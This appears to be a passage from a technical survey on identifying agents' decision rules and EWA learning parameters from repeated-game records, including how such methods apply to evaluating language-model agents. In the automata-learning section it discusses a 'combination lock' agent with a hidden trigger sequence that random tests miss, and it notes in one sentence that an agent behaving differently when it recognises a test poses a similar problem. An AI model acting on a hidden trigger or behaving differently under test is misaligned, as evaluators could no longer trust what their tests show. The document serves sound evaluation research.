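Two decision rules are observationally equivalent on a set of histories if they give each action the same probability at every history in the set. Their likelihoods are then equal whatever the agent does, so no fitting method can distinguish them. Some rules are equivalent on every possible history, and others only on the histories that occurred.

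### Records that fit several rules

The four rules from the first section make identical moves until the opponent defects. Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds and the opponent defects by accident with probability 0.02 in each round, whatever the agent does. The opponent then never defects in about 36 per cent of games (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), and the records of those games contain no evidence about retaliation.

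A single defection by the opponent separates only some of the rules. Tit-for-tat retaliates once and then returns to cooperation. Grim trigger keeps defecting, and so does win-stay lose-shift, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and the rule repeats any move that earns 5. These two differ only after the opponent defects a second time, when win-stay lose-shift earns 1 and switches back to cooperation. The opponent defects at least twice in the first 49 rounds in only 26 per cent of games, so about three-quarters of the records cannot separate the two rules. If the evaluator restarts the game ten times, the chance that none of the ten records separates them falls to about 5 per cent.

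### When actions identify the EWA parameters

The same difficulty arises within a learning model, where two sets of parameter values may imply the same behaviour. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, call the parameters identified if, for any two different sets of values, some possible record has a positive but different probability under each. They prove that EWA's parameters are identified under three conditions:

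- δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, is not 1.
- N(0), the starting experience weight, is not 1/(1 − ρ).
- Against some combination of moves by the others, at least one player has two actions with different payoffs.

The third condition excludes only games in which a player's choice never affects its payoff. The second matters because, if N(0) equals 1/(1 − ρ), the experience weight never changes and divides every payoff by the same number. A larger λ can then cancel a larger N. For example, a player with ρ = 0.5, N(0) = 2 and λ = 1 chooses exactly as a player with ρ = 0, N(0) = 1 and λ = 0.5 does, provided they share φ and δ and start with attractions of 0.

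The first condition excludes belief learners. Suppose a player with δ = 1 and ρ = φ starts with attractions of 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and its opponent always cooperates. Each round's payoffs, 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, equal the current attractions, so averaging them in changes nothing, whatever the value of φ. The player's choices therefore contain no information about how fast it forgets. When δ = 1, the parameters are unidentified only in special cases like this one, but the proposition does not guarantee identification in the others.

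Identification in this sense concerns all the records that could occur, not the one the evaluator has. The proof compares long runs in which a player repeats one action with long runs in which it repeats another. The previous section gave two players, one with δ = 0.5 and λ = 6 and the other with δ = 0 and λ = 1, that an evaluator cannot tell apart from rounds of mutual cooperation. If each defects against a cooperator in round one, the first returns to cooperation in round two about one time in 63,000, and the second about one time in 15. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs some rounds that follow mutual cooperation and some that follow defection against a cooperator.

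Even when the conditions hold, some games yield little information. If one action is best whatever the opponent does, a player that gives forgone payoffs full weight and has a high λ will take that action every time, for any φ. Cabrales and García-Fontes add that when a game is simple or the players are sharp, play settles early and the data hardly vary afterwards. By a standard formula, the information one choice between two actions gives about the gap in their attractions is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the first action. This equals 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so 25 nearly certain choices give about as much information as one evenly balanced choice. A capable AI agent in an easy game may therefore produce a long record from which an evaluator can learn almost nothing about how the agent learns.

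The experience weight causes a similar problem. N(t) approaches 1/(1 − ρ) whatever its starting value, so later rounds identify only the ratio of λ to N. When ρ is small, N(t) gets close to this limit within a few rounds.

Cabrales and García-Fontes prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the record grows, provided old experience fades. If it never fades, the estimates may stay wrong even in an endless game. In a coordination game with two good outcomes, a player whose experience never fades eventually settles on one of them. A player with a high λ very probably settles on the outcome that its starting attractions favour, but a player with a low λ sometimes does too. When that happens, an evaluator who sees only that game will overestimate λ, and further rounds won't correct the error. Restarting the game would, because the player might settle on the other outcome. The next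 section uses simulation to examine how long a record has to be in practice.

### When the agent's rule is outside the family

These results assume that the agent really is an EWA player. If it is not, the model is misspecified and there are no true parameter values to find. Cabrales and García-Fontes note that the estimates still converge, but to the member of the family closest to the agent's rule in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let p(a|h) be the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, and let q(a|h) be the model's probability. The divergence is

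D = Σ_h f(h) Σ_a p(a|h) ln[p(a|h)/q(a|h)],

where f(h) is how often history h comes up. Maximising the likelihood of a long record amounts to minimising D. Since the opponent's play affects f(h), a different opponent can make a different member of the family the closest one, even though the agent's rule has not changed.

Tit-for-tat illustrates how much the estimates can vary. Suppose an evaluator fits an EWA model that responds only to the last round (φ = ρ = 0) and estimates δ and λ. The table compares tit-for-tat's next move with the model's log-odds of cooperating, where a positive value means cooperation is more likely than defection.

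| Last round (agent, opponent) | Tit-for-tat's next move | EWA log-odds of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | λ(3 − 5δ) |
| C, D | D | −λδ |
| D, C | C | λ(3δ − 5) |
| D, D | D | −λ |

The third row is the only row the model cannot match, since 3δ − 5 is negative for every δ between 0 and 1. Now suppose the opponent cooperates at random, with a fixed probability in each round. The next table gives the values that minimise D for three such opponents. Its last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model assigns to tit-for-tat's actual moves.

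| Opponent cooperates | Estimate of δ | Estimate of λ | Mean probability of actual moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 50 per cent of the time | none | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent of the time | 1 | 1.34 | 0.62 |

Tit-for-tat uses neither received nor forgone payoffs, but the δ an evaluator would estimate for it depends on the opponent. Against the mostly cooperative opponent, the most common event is mutual cooperation followed by more cooperation, which the model makes most likely when δ is 0. The evaluator would conclude that the agent ignores forgone payoffs. Against the mostly hostile opponent, the model predicts worst when tit-for-tat cooperates just after earning 5 by defecting. Setting δ to 1 makes that move more likely under the model, so the evaluator would conclude that the agent gives forgone payoffs full weight. Against the evenly random opponent,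 every positive λ makes the fit worse, so the best-fitting EWA player chooses each move with equal probability and δ cannot be estimated. This remains true if the evaluator also fits φ and ρ.

Comparing the fitted model with a simpler rule would expose the problem. Against the first opponent, a rule that cooperates 90 per cent of the time regardless of history gives the agent's moves a geometric mean probability of 0.72, better than the fitted model's 0.63. Allowing φ to vary would improve the fit but, as the previous section showed, could not produce tit-for-tat. Another check is to fit the model separately for each opponent, because estimates that jump from 0 to 1 between opponents are unlikely to describe a stable trait of the agent.

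### Predicting play without learning the strategy

Evaluators who only want to predict what happens next need to know much less. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict the course of a repeated game, provided their prior beliefs meet a condition. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this result to language-model agents.

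An observer starts with a weight on each candidate rule, multiplies each weight by the probability that the rule gave to the agent's latest move, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the observer gives always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger a weight of one third each, then watches 50 rounds of mutual cooperation. All three rules predict cooperation in every round, so the observer predicts every move correctly and its weights never change. After round 50 it still estimates a two-thirds chance that the agent would retaliate against a defection, just as it did before round one, and further rounds of mutual cooperation would not improve that estimate.

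The prior must satisfy absolute continuity, which means that the observer gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the actual play. A prior with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive weight on the true rule, satisfies this condition. If that weight is w, the observer's probability for the whole record is at least w times the true rule's probability for it. The observer's cumulative log-likelihood is therefore never more than ln(1/w) below the true rule's. For a weight of one in a thousand, this limit is 6.9 however long the game lasts, so the observer can make a few bad forecasts but cannot keep making them.

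Finding a prior that contains the agent's rule is harder. A prior that contains only rules that ignore the round number has no grain of truth for an agent like Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games. The observer could not detect this problem from the first nine rounds. The theorem also concerns the long run of an infinite game, so it does not apply to a ten-round game.

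Theorists have debated whether players can meet the condition while also responding optimally to their beliefs. Kang recounts John Nachbar's proofs that these requirements can conflict if players must meet them at every history, including ones never reached. Kang also describes Thomas Norman's later argument that players need to predict and respond well only along the path they follow. Norman found that the conflict remains in some games, so Kang excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. An outside evaluator does not face this conflict because it has to predict the agent but does not have to play well against it.

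Kang proves that language-model agents which sample a belief about the opponent and respond to it will, under certain assumptions, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. An agent that looks only one round ahead should settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. An agent that plans further ahead can sustain cooperation. Kang simulated both kinds of agent with a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games, and the results matched these predictions. Sustained cooperation is evidence against a one-round planner that cares only about its own points. But once two far-sighted agents have settled into cooperation, their actions look the same even if they would respond differently to a defection.

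### When the evaluator chooses the opponent's moves

An evaluator who controls the opponent can create the missing histories. The theory for this case comes from computer science, where the unknown object is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that takes an input, may change state and produces an output. For an agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the inputs are the opponent's moves and the outputs are the agent's own. Always cooperate needs one state. The other three rules need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In tit-for-tat, the opponent's last move sets the state. In grim trigger, a defection by the opponent puts the machine in the defecting state permanently. In win-stay lose-shift, a defection by the opponent switches the state and cooperation leaves it unchanged.

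In 1956, Edward Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine unless the experimenter already has a limit on its number of states, because a larger machine could match every response so far and differ on the next. Given a limit of n states, the task becomes finite, and some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will distinguish any two states that can be told apart at all.

In 1987, Dana Angluin published an efficient method called L\*, which relies on two kinds of query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines both in general terms. In a game, the evaluator makes a membership query by restarting the agent, playing a given sequence of opponent's moves, and observing what the agent plays next. In an equivalence query, the evaluator proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, which is a sequence on which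 the proposed machine fails.

The method groups sequences that lead to the same later behaviour and treats each group as a state. The table shows the answers the method would get from the four rules.

| Opponent's moves so far | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C | C |
| C | C | C | C | C |
| D | C | D | D | D |
| D, C | C | C | D | D |
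| D, D | C | D | D | C |

For tit-for-tat, the response after D reveals a second state. The last two rows show where each input leads from that state, which completes the machine. An evaluator who already knew that the agent followed one of these four rules could identify which one from a single game of four rounds, because the rules produce four different sequences of moves if the opponent opens with D, D, C.

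L\* needs to restart the machine before each query (Easwaran, 2005, *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*). Without a restart, nothing the opponent does can return grim trigger to its first state once it has started defecting. A fresh conversation restarts most language models, but not an agent that carries memories from one game to the next. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to learn without restarts by using homing sequences, which are inputs whose outputs reveal the state the machine has ended up in. Every finite automaton has a homing sequence, but it cannot return the machine to a state it has left for good.

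Equivalence queries are the larger obstacle, because nobody can answer them for an AI agent. Angluin proved that neither membership queries alone nor equivalence queries alone are enough to learn every automaton in a reasonable number of steps. The hard case for membership queries is the combination lock. Suppose an agent cooperates unless the opponent's first ten moves match a secret sequence, in which case it defects from round eleven onwards. It has twelve states: ten to count the correct moves so far, one for a complete match and one for a failed attempt. There are 1,024 possible sequences and each game eliminates only one, so the evaluator may need 1,023 games to identify the secret one. With a twenty-move sequence, the number exceeds a million. If somebody who knew the agent's rule could answer equivalence queries, the evaluator could propose that the agent always cooperates, and the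 counterexample would reveal the sequence.

In practice, evaluators replace the equivalence query with tests. Angluin's 1988 paper shows how many random tests a proposal must pass before an evaluator can accept it as approximately correct. To be 95 per cent confident that a first proposal is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of sequences, an evaluator needs 369 tests without a failure. If the tests are random ten-move sequences, they have only about a 30 per cent chance of including the combination. "Always cooperates" will therefore probably pass, and it meets the standard, since it is wrong on only one sequence in 1,024. The guarantee covers only opponents who play like the random tests, which excludes an opponent who knows the combination. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test poses a similar problem, except that the trigger need not be a sequence of moves.

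These results can be used to check some published estimates of how much interaction the task requires. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which language models have to uncover 96 hidden rules by experiment. Some of these rules are opponents' strategies in games. They calculate the minimum number of queries needed for each type of rule and use it to judge how efficiently the models explore.

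For an opponent that repeats a fixed cycle of P moves, their figure is P + 1 rounds, enough to see the whole cycle and confirm it with one more move. That is too few if the evaluator doesn't know P. For example, an opponent repeating CCCCCDC, a cycle of seven, first differs from one repeating CCCCCD, a cycle of six, in round twelve, so eight rounds are not enough to tell them apart. Without a limit on the length of the cycle, no number of rounds is enough, as Moore pointed out.

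For an opponent that is a finite automaton with S states and |A| actions, Yin and colleagues state that the number of membership queries grows in proportion to S × |A|. For the twelve-state lock, that product is 24, against a worst case of 1,023 games. The lock is an extreme case, but the figure is too low even when equivalence queries are available to help. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, prove that any method which learns every machine with n states and k inputs must satisfy

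M + (⌈n/2⌉ − 1)E ≥ (k − 1)⌊n/2⌋(⌈n/2⌉ − 1),

where M is the number of membership-type queries and E the number of equivalence queries that return a counterexample, both in the worst case. The half-brackets mean rounding up or down. With two inputs, 100 states and no equivalence queries, M must be at least 2,450. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the bound, while S × |A| only doubles.

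Yin and colleagues also give a general lower bound, the logarithm of the number of candidate rules divided by the logarithm of the number of possible responses. This bound is correct but can be far below the number of games needed. It gives ten games for the lock because it assumes that each response could halve the list of candidates. Their general upper bound is the teaching dimension, the number of examples that a helpful teacher would need to single out any rule. The lock is a counterexample to this bound, because an evaluator may need 1,023 examples to find a combination that a teacher who knows it could show with one.

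The automaton results assume that the agent always responds the same way to the same inputs. If it chooses at random, the evaluator has to repeat each sequence to estimate the probabilities, and halving the error takes about four times as many repetitions. An evaluator can sometimes work out Moore's limit on the number of states from the agent's setup. A deterministic agent that sees only the last ten rounds and not the round number can distinguish at most 1,398,101 histories, so it needs no more states than that. This makes identification possible in principle, but nobody could test all those histories, so the evaluator has to assume that the agent's rule is much simpler than its memory allows.

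### Goals and irrationality

Even a complete decision rule would not determine the agent's goal, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, possibly badly. Behaviour reveals only the combination of the two. Suppose an agent always cooperates against a steady cooperator, earning 3 points a round when it could earn 5 by defecting. It may want few points and plan perfectly, or it may want many points and reliably choose the worst option. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every action unchanged, in every game and against every opponent.

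EWA has the same symmetry. Reversing the sign of all the payoffs and of λ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged after any history. The fitting procedure avoids this ambiguity by assuming that λ is positive and that players want the points in the payoff table. The estimate of δ also depends on this assumption. During mutual cooperation, a player with δ = 0 and λ = 1 who wants its own points behaves exactly like a player with δ = 1 and λ = 3 who wants a high total for the two players, if the other parameters are the same. Mutual cooperation produces a total of 6 and a lone defection produces 5, so the second player prefers to cooperate even though it takes full account of what defection would bring. These two players would behave differently after the opponent defected.

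Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the sensible one, because some absurd explanations are just as simple. In one, the agent plans perfectly and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. In another, it has no goal and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless. Each takes hardly any longer to write down than the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply.

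Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that a parallel argument would imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, though they do. This is a good reason to suspect that the argument proves too much. But physicists separate the two by comparing systems with different initial conditions and assuming that the laws are the same in all of them. An evaluator who changes the payoff table and watches how the agent responds must likewise assume that either the goal or the planner stays the same.

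In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues asked whether an observer could learn a planner's biases from tasks with known goals, then use those biases to infer its goals in other tasks. Their method assumes that the biases carry over between tasks. An evaluator could try this with an AI agent by telling it to maximise its own points and measuring its mistakes, then removing the instruction and using those measurements to infer the agent's goal. The inference would depend on the agent having adopted the goal it was given, and on its making the same mistakes without the instruction.

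An evaluator who only wants to predict the agent's moves can ignore this ambiguity, because goal-and-planner pairs that produce the same rule also produce the same moves. The ambiguity matters when the planner changes. If developers made the steady cooperator better at getting what it wants, it would start to defect if it had wanted points all along, but would keep cooperating if it had wanted few points.

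## Tests on simulated players whose rule is known

An evaluator who fits a model to a real player cannot check whether it matches the player's actual rule, because nobody knows that rule. Researchers therefore test the fitting method on simulated players. They program the players with a chosen rule, let them play, and fit the candidate models to the record as if the rule were unknown. After many repetitions, they count how often the method picks the right rule, or measure how close its estimates come to the true parameters (parameter recovery).

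Suppose one candidate rule is to cooperate with probability 0.5 in every round, another is to cooperate with probability 0.6, and the method picks the rule with the higher likelihood. In a 30-round game, it picks the 0.6 rule if the player cooperates at least 17 times. Even when the method is working correctly, it picks the wrong rule in 29 per cent of games, whichever of the two rules the player is programmed with. With 500 rounds, the error rate falls to about 1 per cent.

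### Telling one learning rule from another

By 2000, economists had several methods for working out which learning rule their subjects were using. Salmon (2001) tested four of them in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*. He simulated experiments in normal-form games, where a table gives the payoffs for every combination of actions, and fitted the four models to the simulated choices. All four had difficulty distinguishing between the rules that had generated the data.

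In a follow-up paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon (2004) described this as a lack of power. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a model when the model is wrong. If a test with little power fails to reject a reinforcement model, the subject may still be a belief learner, because the test would often fail to reject that model for a belief learner too. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of learning in games, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) set aside the literature that fits such models to experiments, mostly for lack of space but also because of Salmon's result.

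James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the cause by simulating EWA players in two bidding tasks. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the bidder submits a bid, a random draw sets the price, and the bidder buys at that price if its bid is at least as high. Players with different parameters played 50 rounds of a task with the same random draws. James and Reagle then compared the players' probabilities for each possible next bid, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

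James and Reagle compared every simulated player with a fictitious-play learner (δ = φ = 1), and tried six settings for how payoffs accumulate. The bids of a reinforcement learner with δ = 0 and φ = 1 did not differ significantly from the fictitious-play learner's in five of the six settings in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak task and in four of the six in the sealed-bid auction, although one would expect the two to bid quite differently.

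James and Reagle found that changing the parameters visibly changed the attractions, but that the logit rule removed most of the difference. They set both λ and the item's value to 1, so many attractions were close together. At this λ, a player is only 1.28 times as likely to choose one bid as another whose attraction is 0.25 lower. The result may not apply to players who respond more sharply to payoffs. The result also depends on the amount of data. In their tables, a gap becomes significant at about 0.096, the usual threshold for a sample of 200 bids. The gaps between reinforcement and fictitious play ranged from about 0.04 to 0.08 across the five settings. The two rules did produce different bids, but a sample of 200 would not reliably show the difference.

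James and Reagle also kept the parameters fixed and changed the random draws 999 times. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak task, their test nearly always found significant differences between players with identical parameters. Some of these results are puzzling, because if δ and φ are both 0, only the latest bid has any attraction, and with λ = 1 the next bid should be almost random whatever the earlier draws were. Still, the same rule can produce different behaviour in two runs, because a reinforcement learner's attractions depend on which of its bids happened to pay.

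### How long the record has to be

The conditions in the previous section guarantee that EWA estimates approach the true values as the record grows, but they don't establish how quickly. Cabrales and García-Fontes measured the speed with 14 simulated EWA players, seven in each of two roles. In every round, each player met a randomly chosen partner from the other role. They ran 200 simulations and fitted the model to each player separately.

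The conditions favoured the fitting method. The fitted model was the one that had produced the data, and the researchers estimated only φ, δ and λ. They fixed ρ, N(0) and the starting attractions, having found that they could not estimate ρ or N(0) with reasonable precision. The table shows the average maximum-likelihood estimates for one of the players in two games. One is a coordination game, where the best action depends on what the partner does. In the other, one of this player's two actions is always better.

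| Game | Rounds | φ (true value 0.7) | δ (true value 0.7) | λ (true value 0.4) | Fits that did not converge, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 30 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 117 |
| Coordination | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One action always better | 30 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 160 |
| One action always better | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0 |

After 30 rounds, a common length for laboratory experiments, the estimated player forgets faster and responds to payoffs more sharply than the real one. In the second game, the estimated player remembers almost nothing. Across all 14 players, about half of the 30-round fits did not converge, meaning the search routine never settled on a best set of values. Cabrales and García-Fontes attribute this to records that vary so little that many combinations of parameters explain them well. Records of 50 and 100 rounds were not much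 better, and the estimates became reasonably precise only at around 500.

An evaluator who relied on the standard errors would also be much too confident in the estimates. In the 30-round coordination game, this player's true φ lay more than two standard errors from the estimate in 36 per cent of fits, when the expected rate is about 5 per cent.

Some of the figures for 1,000 rounds may be unreliable. For each player, the paper gives the same number of failed fits in both games, so one set is probably a copying error. The typical error of 0.006 it gives for this player's λ in the coordination game also seems too small. An unbiased estimate of a λ of 0.4 from 1,000 two-action choices would have a typical error of at least 0.019, even if every round were as informative as possible. An error of a few hundredths would still be far smaller than the 0.38 reported for 30 rounds.

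Cabrales and García-Fontes explain the upward bias in estimates of λ with a player that doesn't learn. It has two actions whose payoffs differ by, say, 1 point, and it takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ)). If it does so K times in T rounds, the estimate of λ is ln(K/(T − K)). With 30 rounds and K = 22, the estimate is 1.01. Raising K to 26 increases it to 1.87, but lowering K to 18 reduces it only to 0.41. Chance errors in K are about equally likely in either direction, so the estimate is too high on average. Requiring λ to be non-negative adds to the bias because it removes the lowest estimates. If the player makes the better choice all 30 times, as a player with λ = 3 does in 23 per cent of games, the estimate has no upper limit.

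The low estimates of φ partly compensate for the high estimates of λ, because a payoff from one round earlier affects the current choice in proportion to φ times λ. In the 30-round coordination game, the product of the two average estimates is 0.31, close to the true value of 0.28. A fit can therefore estimate the effect of recent payoffs fairly accurately even when both parameter estimates are wrong.

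### Players who differ from one another

Experimenters may pool their subjects when each subject's record is short, but differences between players can lower a pooled estimate of δ. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that the resulting bias towards reinforcement learning and against belief learning can be severe. It affects both comparisons of how well the two models fit and the relative weight of the two kinds of learning in hybrid models such as EWA.

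The bias can arise even if every player is a belief learner. Suppose two players have seen the same moves by their opponents and make the same forecast, which slightly favours action A over action B. One has a high λ and chooses A 95 per cent of the time, while the other has a low λ and chooses A 55 per cent of the time. In the pooled record, a choice of A is more likely to have come from the first player, so another A follows it 80 per cent of the time. A choice of B probably came from the second player, so A follows it only 59 per cent of the time.

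In a belief model, a player's own last choice has no effect once the opponents' moves are known. A single belief model fitted to both players therefore cannot explain the difference between 80 and 59 per cent. A model with a low δ can explain it, so the evaluator would conclude that the players reinforce their own choices, though neither does. A similar problem affects predictions for new games. *Homogeneity Bias* argues that a single λ fitted to a mixed population should not be expected to stay the same from game to game.

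### Players who change their rule

A fit with fixed parameters also assumes that each player keeps the same rule throughout. Because fits to choices had so little power, Salmon collected other evidence in a follow-up study. His subjects played a game with four actions for 40 rounds. At rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, they explained how they were choosing, and Salmon sorted the answers into 17 categories. The table gives the percentage of all subjects who reported each of six rules.

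| Reported rule | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random or for no particular reason | 17 | 12 | 22 | 33 |
| Reinforcement | 15 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some other reply to the opponent's past moves | 9 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Looking for a pattern in the opponent's moves | 11 | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Best reply to an opponent assumed to use reinforcement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

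The two textbook rules together account for 17 per cent of the answers at round 10 and none at round 40. Some people who said they chose at random may have been following a rule they could not describe. But the answers changed too much during the game to support the assumption of a fixed rule. Salmon concluded that people learn which rule to use as well as which action to take.

The rules also depended on what subjects could look up. In some sessions, subjects could at first see only their own past choices and payoffs, and 27 per cent of them reported reinforcement at round 10. In sessions where they could see the opponent's past moves from the start, 4 per cent did. A language model's prompt similarly limits the information available to it, so an evaluator who leaves out the opponent's moves may find that the model is a reinforcement learner partly because of that omission.

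Studies that infer changes of rule from choices support the same conclusion. *Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games* describes an experiment with two runs of 15 rounds. The choices supported a model in which players shift towards rules that have done well, though players differed from one another. *Part-Time Bayesians* uses hidden Markov models, in which a player follows a rule that the observer cannot see and that may change between choices. Most of its subjects used both Bayesian updating and simple reinforcement.

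### Remedies

Evaluators usually account for differences between players with a random-parameter model, in which each player's parameters come from a distribution. They then estimate that distribution instead of one value for everybody. Cabrales and García-Fontes simulated players whose φ came from a beta distribution centred on 0.5, with both shape parameters equal to 2. Each simulated data set combined ten sessions of 30 rounds. The average estimates of the shape parameters were 2.01 and 2.02, and the average estimates of δ and λ matched their true values of 0.50.

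The bias had almost disappeared, although the individual games were as short as before. But the typical errors in the two shape parameters were still 0.52 and 0.30, and 62 of the 200 fits did not converge. The researchers had also given the method the right kind of distribution, and they warn that even a mildly wrong choice can cause serious bias. Wilcox, however, found that random-parameter estimates are much less biased than pooled ones even when the assumed distribution is wrong.

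A random-parameter fit mainly describes a population. An evaluator who wants to know about particular players can use a hierarchical model, which estimates the population distribution and each player's parameters together. *Application*, a chapter on fitting EWA to experimental data, recommends a Bayesian version as a fairly straightforward way to correct the bias that Wilcox described. A hierarchical model pulls the estimates for players with little data towards the group average, which makes sense for people from one subject pool but could hide real differences between AI models from different developers.

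Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, simulated EWA players in matching pennies and found a ridge in the likelihood, along which different values of λ and δ with the same product λδ fit almost equally well. They addressed this by estimating λδ as a single parameter alongside λ. The search routine then works better, and the evaluator can divide the estimate of λδ by the estimate of λ to get δ. The division is unreliable when λ is close to zero, because the choices of a player who hardly responds to payoffs provide little evidence of which payoffs it considers.

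They also separated the benefit of longer games from the benefit of more players. The starting attractions and N(0) affect mainly the early rounds, so a longer game adds almost no evidence about them, while another player adds a new set of early rounds. They recommend maximum likelihood and report that it performs well at the usual sample sizes if there are enough players. This is compatible with the poor results of Cabrales and García-Fontes, who had to estimate each player's parameters from that player's choices alone, since pooling choices across players helps when the players share a rule.

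Better search routines address a different weakness. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, studied multi-armed bandits, tasks in which one player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In the basic model they fit, the value of option i changes by

x_i(t) = (1 − α)x_i(t − 1) + αβu_i(t),

where u_i(t) is 1 if the player chose the option and received a reward, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α plays the part of 1 − φ, and β is the sensitivity to reward. A reward from k rounds before the latest one has a weight of αβ(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the weights are 0.30, 0.21, 0.147 and so on.

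This strict geometric decline makes the fitting problem non-convex, so a search can stop at a set of values that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Zhu and colleagues require only that the weights be non-negative and never increase with age, which allows a sequence such as 0.3, 0.3, 0.1. This relaxed problem is convex, so a standard routine can find its best solution. On simulated and real data, their method performed about as well as the best existing ones and took much less time, so it would help an evaluator who has thousands of records to fit. It cannot help when the record is uninformative, because even a perfect search can only return one of the many parameter values that explain the choices equally well.

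More informative games can help distinguish between decision rules. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins designed a game in which learning theory and equilibrium theory predict clearly different frequencies for one action, so an experimenter can decide between the theories by counting how often players take it. But an evaluator choosing between reinforcement and belief learning needs a game in which those two rules predict different behavior.

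One way to build such a game is to add the same constant to every payoff. *Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory* (Xie, 2021) points out that this can change what EWA and similar models predict, although it would make no difference in standard choice theory. In EWA, it raises the attraction of the chosen action more than that of the others whenever δ is less than 1. For the player in the worked round of mutual cooperation, with λ = 1 and attractions starting at 0, adding 10 points to every payoff raises the chance of cooperating again from 0.57 to 0.95 if δ is 0.5, but leaves it at 0.26 if δ is 1. An evaluator could run both versions of the game and estimate δ from the difference in the agent's choices, provided the larger numbers did not affect the agent in some other way.

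### What changes with an AI agent

Laboratory experiments rarely last 500 rounds because subjects get tired and have to be paid, but thousands of rounds with a language model are comparatively cheap. The evaluator can also restart the model with the same prompt and no memory of earlier games, which gives many players with the same rule as long as the provider does not change the model. Pooling their records avoids the bias that Wilcox found and provides the many sets of early rounds that Ichimura and Bracht needed to estimate the starting values. Seventeen games of 30 rounds contain 510 choices, about as many as Cabrales and García-Fontes needed from a single game. In games where play soon settles, restarts are probably more useful than one long game because they contain more rounds in which the agent is still adjusting.

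If an agent sees the past only through its prompt, the evaluator can present the same history thousands of times and record the agent's next choice, which no experimenter can do with a person. If the agent makes a choice with probability 0.3, the estimate of that probability would have a standard error of about 0.014 after 1,000 repetitions. Such repetition would have settled the comparison between reinforcement and fictitious play in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak task. With 10,000 bids, the threshold for a significant gap falls from 0.096 to 0.014, well below the gaps of 0.04 to 0.08 between the two rules.

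Repeating runs helps only if the agent's choices vary. At temperature 0 they hardly do, so treating a thousand near-identical runs as independent would make the standard errors far too small. The evaluator has to vary the opponent's moves or the payoffs instead. If an agent almost always takes the action with the highest attraction, the estimate of λ will also move towards infinity, as it did for the player that made the better choice in all 30 rounds.

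In very long games, the agent's rule may change during play. The list of past rounds in the prompt might grow from five entries to 500, and the model may not respond to a long list as it does to a short one. Fitting the early and late rounds separately would show whether the estimates drift. Playing many short games instead reduces the problem, but shows only how the agent plays short games.

Before collecting any data, an evaluator can run the recovery test with the opponents, payoffs, number of rounds and number of restarts planned for the experiment. If the method cannot recover the parameters of simulated players under those conditions, its estimates for the agent will mean little. After fitting the agent, the evaluator can simulate players with the estimated values and check whether a second fit recovers those values. Researchers who look for rules written as computer programs can test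 their search in the same way.

A recovery test that uses only EWA players cannot show how the method handles a player outside the EWA family. More data is easy to collect but does not help, since a longer record only gives a more precise estimate of the closest wrong rule. The evaluator can include other kinds of simulated players, such as tit-for-tat with occasional slips, and see whether the checks on the fit reveal the mismatch. Salmon's tests rejected too few wrong models, but with tens of thousands of choices, an evaluator will probably be able to reject every simple model, including ones that predict the agent well. The size of the prediction errors then matters more than whether a test rejects the model.

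## Learning models fitted to language models in single-player choice tasks

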